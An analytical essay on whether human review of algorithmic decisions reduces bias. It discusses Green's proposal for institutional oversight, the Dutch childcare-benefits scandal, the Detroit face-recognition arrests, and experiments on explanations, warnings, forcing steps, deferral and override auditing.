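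He would keep people in these decisions but add "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it suits the task, that it improves staff decisions and that the planned human review works. Then the public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If officials trusted an algorithm only if staff often overrode it, they would have to improve or abandon it.

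### How strong the critique is

Later evidence is more favourable to human reviewers than Green's survey, but not enough to refute him. On some measures, the judge in Dane County and the hotline workers in Allegheny County did better than the tools would have done alone. But neither result shows that people recognised a biased recommendation and corrected it. Green claims that people cannot do this reliably, and he already mentions the hotline workers as an exception.

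His proposal also favours an agency's current practice. If the agency can't prove that a tool helps, staff carry on without it, even if their own decisions are more biased. A small agency may be unable to get that proof, since only a very large trial can detect a moderate change in a racial gap. Green could answer that an agency with so little evidence should not experiment on people's liberty or income. That argument is persuasive for a new, untested tool, but less so where records suggest that a tool has narrowed a gap, as Rittenhouse and colleagues found in Allegheny County.

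Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, thinks research on oversight focuses too much on the professional who uses the system. It also matters whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Article 22 offers something like this by letting people ask for human intervention. Green objects that this kind of safeguard comes after the harm, can be slow, and requires knowledge or means that many people lack.

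### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how officials can review every selected case and still carry out a discriminatory policy. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) and Dutch official inquiries describe roughly this sequence:

1. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.
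2. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for a manual check. The official was not told why the model had given an application a high score.
3. Officials asked parents for documents and could suspend payments in the meantime. They often treated a small mistake, such as a missing signature, as a reason to reclaim the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.
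4. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused an ordinary repayment plan.

Careful checking at the second step would not have made the process fair. In an invented example, 20% of both Dutch and non-Dutch parents have made a small mistake in their paperwork, and the model selects 50 of 1,000 Dutch parents and 150 of 1,000 non-Dutch parents. If officials find every mistake in the selected files and make none themselves, 10 Dutch and 30 non-Dutch families lose their benefit. The officials treat every file they review alike, but they never see the mistakes in the files the model did not select.

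The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The ruling concerned the use of the data, not a lack of human review. A rule against solely automated decisions might not have helped, because an official handled each selected file.

The model did not cause the whole scandal. Fraud investigators also targeted childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on one such agency covered more than 200 families. Officials demanded harsh repayments because of how they interpreted the law, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned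 the following month. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, but that number does not show how many the model had selected.

### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

In the Dutch case, the officials had no explanation of the score. Detroit police had an explicit warning about the result they received, and arrested the wrong man anyway. Kashmir Hill reported the case of Robert Williams in the *New York Times* in 2020:

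1. After a theft from a shop in 2018, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face-recognition software. It returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams, who is Black.
2. The report stated that the match was only an investigative lead and not sufficient grounds for an arrest, so detectives had to find other evidence.
3. A detective put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. She picked Williams.
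4. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Green writes that police arrested Williams solely because of the face-recognition match. Police formally had a second piece of evidence, a witness identification, but it was hardly independent of the match. Face-recognition software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees the result next to five other faces is likely to choose it whether or not it is right.

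Such a line-up can prove little, as a rough calculation shows. Detroit's police chief estimated that the software, used alone, would be wrong about 96% of the time. At that rate, 100 matches would include about 4 guilty suspects and 96 innocent ones. If police put them all in line-ups, and witnesses picked 90% of the guilty suspects and 30% of the innocent ones, they would pick about 4 guilty people and 29 innocent ones.

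The line-up failed again in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023 for a carjacking. According to the *New York Times*, the victim picked her from a line-up that used an eight-year-old photo of her. She was eight months pregnant at her arrest, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

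After Williams's arrest, the software companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green thinks the chief and the companies bear more responsibility, because they chose to use software known to be less accurate on Black faces in a city where most residents are Black. Police data also showed that the department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects, so Black residents would have faced nearly all the risk of false arrest even if officers had checked every match equally well.

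These cases show how a check fails, but not how often. The *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. To calculate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many false matches police received and how many they discarded. Successful checks rarely make the news, and some innocent people may never learn that software led the police to them.

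The AI Act will require at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each of them would accept 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 9% would pass both checks. But if the same resemblances fooled both people, 30% would still pass. The Act lets EU or national law waive the second check for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

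## Changes to human review that have been tested

Better explanations might have helped the Dutch benefits officials, and a better-placed warning might have helped the Detroit police. Researchers have tested both remedies. They have also varied when reviewers see the algorithm's advice, how much of it they may alter and which cases they get. Some of these experiments measured a gap between groups, while others measured only accuracy or how often people followed the advice.

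### Explanations

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 lay people whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same AI recommendations. The AI was wrong about six of them, mistaking three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors, in line with gender stereotypes. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw highlights on the words behind the recommendation, which were either job-related ("research") or gendered ("husband").

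Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers and 22% of the men, a gap of 19.3 points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, while job-related highlights widened it.

Neither kind of highlight helped people tell right advice from wrong. Accuracy was between 57% and 59.5% in all three groups, with no significant differences. Gendered highlights made people more willing to reverse the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not the label was correct. The gap between women and men narrowed because participants mistook fewer female professors for teachers and more male professors.

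More frequent overriding alone could account for much of this. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have misjudged three of the four women professors and none of the three men, a gap of 75 percentage points. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people overrode the AI 4.5 points more often with gendered highlights than with job-related ones. Under the override formula given earlier, that many extra overrides, made at random, would reduce a 75-point gap by about 7 points. The gaps for the two kinds of highlight differed by at least 9.6 points.

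Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. The ratio of good overrides to bad ones was about the same in both groups. A vendor could therefore win reviewers' trust by keeping gendered words out of the explanation, even if the model's recommendations stayed as biased as before.

### Warnings about the AI's bias

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations and warnings separately and together. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The AI favoured men, approving three of every five men and two of every five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and attending a women's college counted against the applicant.

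After judging ten applicants, participants read a warning that gave the AI's approval rates for men and women and said these rates failed the four-fifths rule. Some also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows how the ratio of women's to men's approval rates changed, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

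| Change | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Warning added, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Warning and college chart added, no explanations | – | +0.06 |
| Warning added, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Warning and college chart added, with explanations | – | +0.16* |
| Explanations and warning, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 |
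| Explanations, warning and chart, compared with neither | – | +0.03 |

Explanations alone made decisions less equal, even though people who could see that the AI took gender into account were more likely to call it unfair. Adding the warnings roughly reversed this effect. On this evidence, an employer that doesn't use explanations has little reason to expect fairer decisions from adding both explanations and warnings.

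Explanations revealing the use of gender widened the gap in Goyal and colleagues' study but narrowed it in the experiment with biographies. The gendered highlights in the biographies gave no good reason to accept a recommendation. Goyal and colleagues' explanations listed gender beside the size of the loan and the applicant's job, so participants could dismiss gender and still find grounds for refusing a woman, as some did. Another participant wrote after the warning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

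The effect of the warnings is less certain than that of the explanations, because everyone received a warning between the two rounds and practice could explain some of the change. Reminding people of their own stereotypes is another option, but the association test in Wilson and colleagues' CV experiment gave only weak evidence for it.

A newer experiment put the warning into the explanation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. They concluded that the charts made decisions significantly fairer, but the unequal numbers of cases in the three conditions could have produced this result.

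Daish and colleagues calculated the gap for each participant and ignored its direction, so chance errors in opposite directions could not cancel out. Participants were right roughly 60% of the time throughout. With only four candidates of each race, a person with that accuracy for both Black and white candidates would still show a sizeable gap by luck.

| | Alone (8 cases) | With AI (16 cases) | With AI and chart (32 cases) |
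|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap in accuracy by race (points) | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Expected from an unbiased person (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of cases. But chance alone would produce a fall about as large as the one they measured, so the experiment is poor evidence that the charts reduced bias. A repeat with equal numbers of cases would show whether they do.

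### Deciding before seeing the advice

Explanations do little to help a reviewer who doesn't think about them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", or arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept advice, in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

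Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The three forcing steps worked about equally well. These are the results for meals where the AI was wrong:

| | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% |
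| Advice with a forcing step | 48% | 27% |

The forcing steps undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice. Across all the meals, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one, which implies that the steps also led them to reject some good advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them from following wrong advice. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from the steps, so the benefit in an office may depend on who reviews the advice.

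A hypothetical example shows how the result from Buçinca and colleagues could affect a disparity between demographic groups, which they did not measure. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 30 of 100 qualified women and 10 of 100 qualified men. If reviewers accept 64% of these rejections, about 19 women and 6 men are turned down. If they accept 48%, about 14 women and 5 men are, and the gap falls from about 13 percentage points to about 10.

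That calculation assumes the reviewers have no prejudice of their own. A forcing step gives more weight to a person's first opinion, so using one in Avery and colleagues' recruitment experiments might have preserved the bias that the AI's scores removed.

### How much reviewers may change

An employer can also choose how freely reviewers may alter a recommendation. Sele and Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, as they explain in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students predicted strangers' maths test results from short profiles, and could get an estimate from either a statistical model or other people. The researchers matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical.

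When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, they preferred the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised that figure by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

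One likely reason is that the students had only a short profile to work from. If a person's results are hard for a model to predict from such a profile, they may be just as hard for a student to predict. Allegheny County's hotline workers, who did catch wrong scores, had much more information.

Records from Allegheny County and Kentucky allow comparisons between racial groups, which Sele and Chugunova did not make. In Allegheny County, the racial gap narrowed most where a high score made investigation the default. Kentucky's bail reform also set a default based on risk scores, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* notes, but judges' uneven overrides helped to widen the racial gap. A default can equalise treatment only if reviewers make few exceptions or make them evenly across groups.

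### Giving each case to whoever is likely to do better

Instead of having a person review everything, a bank could let its model decide some files and pass the rest to a loan officer. The usual approach, rejection learning, passes on the cases the model is unsure about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", which also takes account of how well the person would decide. The model passes on a case when

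expected loss of the person + c < expected loss of the model

Here c is an optional charge for using the person's time. Training learns the model's predictions and the passing rule together, by minimising the total over all cases of

(1 − s) · loss(model) + s · (loss(person) + c)

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides the case itself. If the person's loss were the same on every case, this would reduce to rejection learning. The two differ when the person has particular strengths and weaknesses. In Madras and colleagues' example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty.

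A biased person changes the rule in the same way. In an invented example where c is zero, each group has 100 doubtful loan files, and the model would get 25 wrong in each group. The loan officer would get 15 wrong in group A but 35 in group B, mostly by refusing people who would repay.

| Who decides the doubtful files | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides all of them (rejection learning) | 15 | 35 | 50 | 20 |
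| Officer decides A, model decides B (learning to defer) | 15 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Model decides all of them | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

Learning to defer makes the fewest errors and halves the gap, because it keeps group B's files away from an officer who judges them badly. To narrow the gap further, Madras and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the groups' error rates. If the bank minimises total errors plus a weight times the gap, any weight above 1 means that group A's files no longer go to the officer either. This closes the gap by levelling down again, since group A suffers ten more errors and group B gains nothing.

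Madras and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of simulated decision-maker. One was accurate but indifferent to fairness, one was highly biased, and one was unreliable about some groups. They report that deferring improved the combined system's accuracy, fairness, or both. The method treats the person's way of deciding as fixed, but real officers might decide differently if they saw only hard cases or only cases from group A.

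The bank would also need to know how often its officers are wrong about each group, which is hard to learn without knowing whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people rather than one. But a rule based on the average officer would keep group B's files even from an officer who judges them well. In Europe, the decisions the model makes itself would also count as solely automated under Article 22, so the bank would need one of that article's exceptions.

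### Monitoring overrides and outcomes

None of these remedies is reliable enough for an employer to stop checking the results after adopting it. The employer can log how often reviewers override recommendations for each group and audit the final decisions. No trial seems to have tested whether such monitoring narrows gaps between groups, but there is good evidence that it can find them, since the check of each pymetrics position revealed disparities that did not show in the overall figures.

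A useful log needs a lot of cases. Suppose reviewers reverse 15% of the model's rejections of men and 10% of its rejections of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an employer needs about 680 rejections in each group. A large bank could collect these in weeks, but a small firm might never have enough. Pooling all the reviewers' decisions produces enough cases sooner, but one reviewer's bias towards men can then cancel out another's bias towards women.

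Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the effect of first seeing advice from the effect of getting used to it, so the log also has to record how long each reviewer has used the system. Suppose the gap between two groups is 10 points without advice, 7 points when reviewers first get it, and 12 points after six months. First seeing the advice narrows the gap by 3 points, but getting used to it widens the gap by 5, for a net increase of 2. In a one-week pilot, the tool would have appeared to narrow the gap.

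According to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, judges in Virginia relied less on risk scores over time and were lenient towards young defendants despite high scores.

Checking whether overrides were right usually requires knowing the correct answer, which may not exist in college admissions. The admissions experiment avoided this problem by randomly showing officers the score from one of two equally accurate models. An employer could do the same continuously and check whether its decisions follow the score more closely for one group than for another, though a precise comparison would require more applications than the university had.

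Auditing final outcomes is simpler, and it can reveal harms visible only in aggregate, such as small disparities that multiply across two steps. The employer needs each applicant's protected attributes and the result of every step, including for applications that no reviewer saw. But if managers reward reviewers for a small gap between groups, reviewers can produce one by reversing decisions at random. The audit must also check decision quality, for example by having a second person judge a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's choice.
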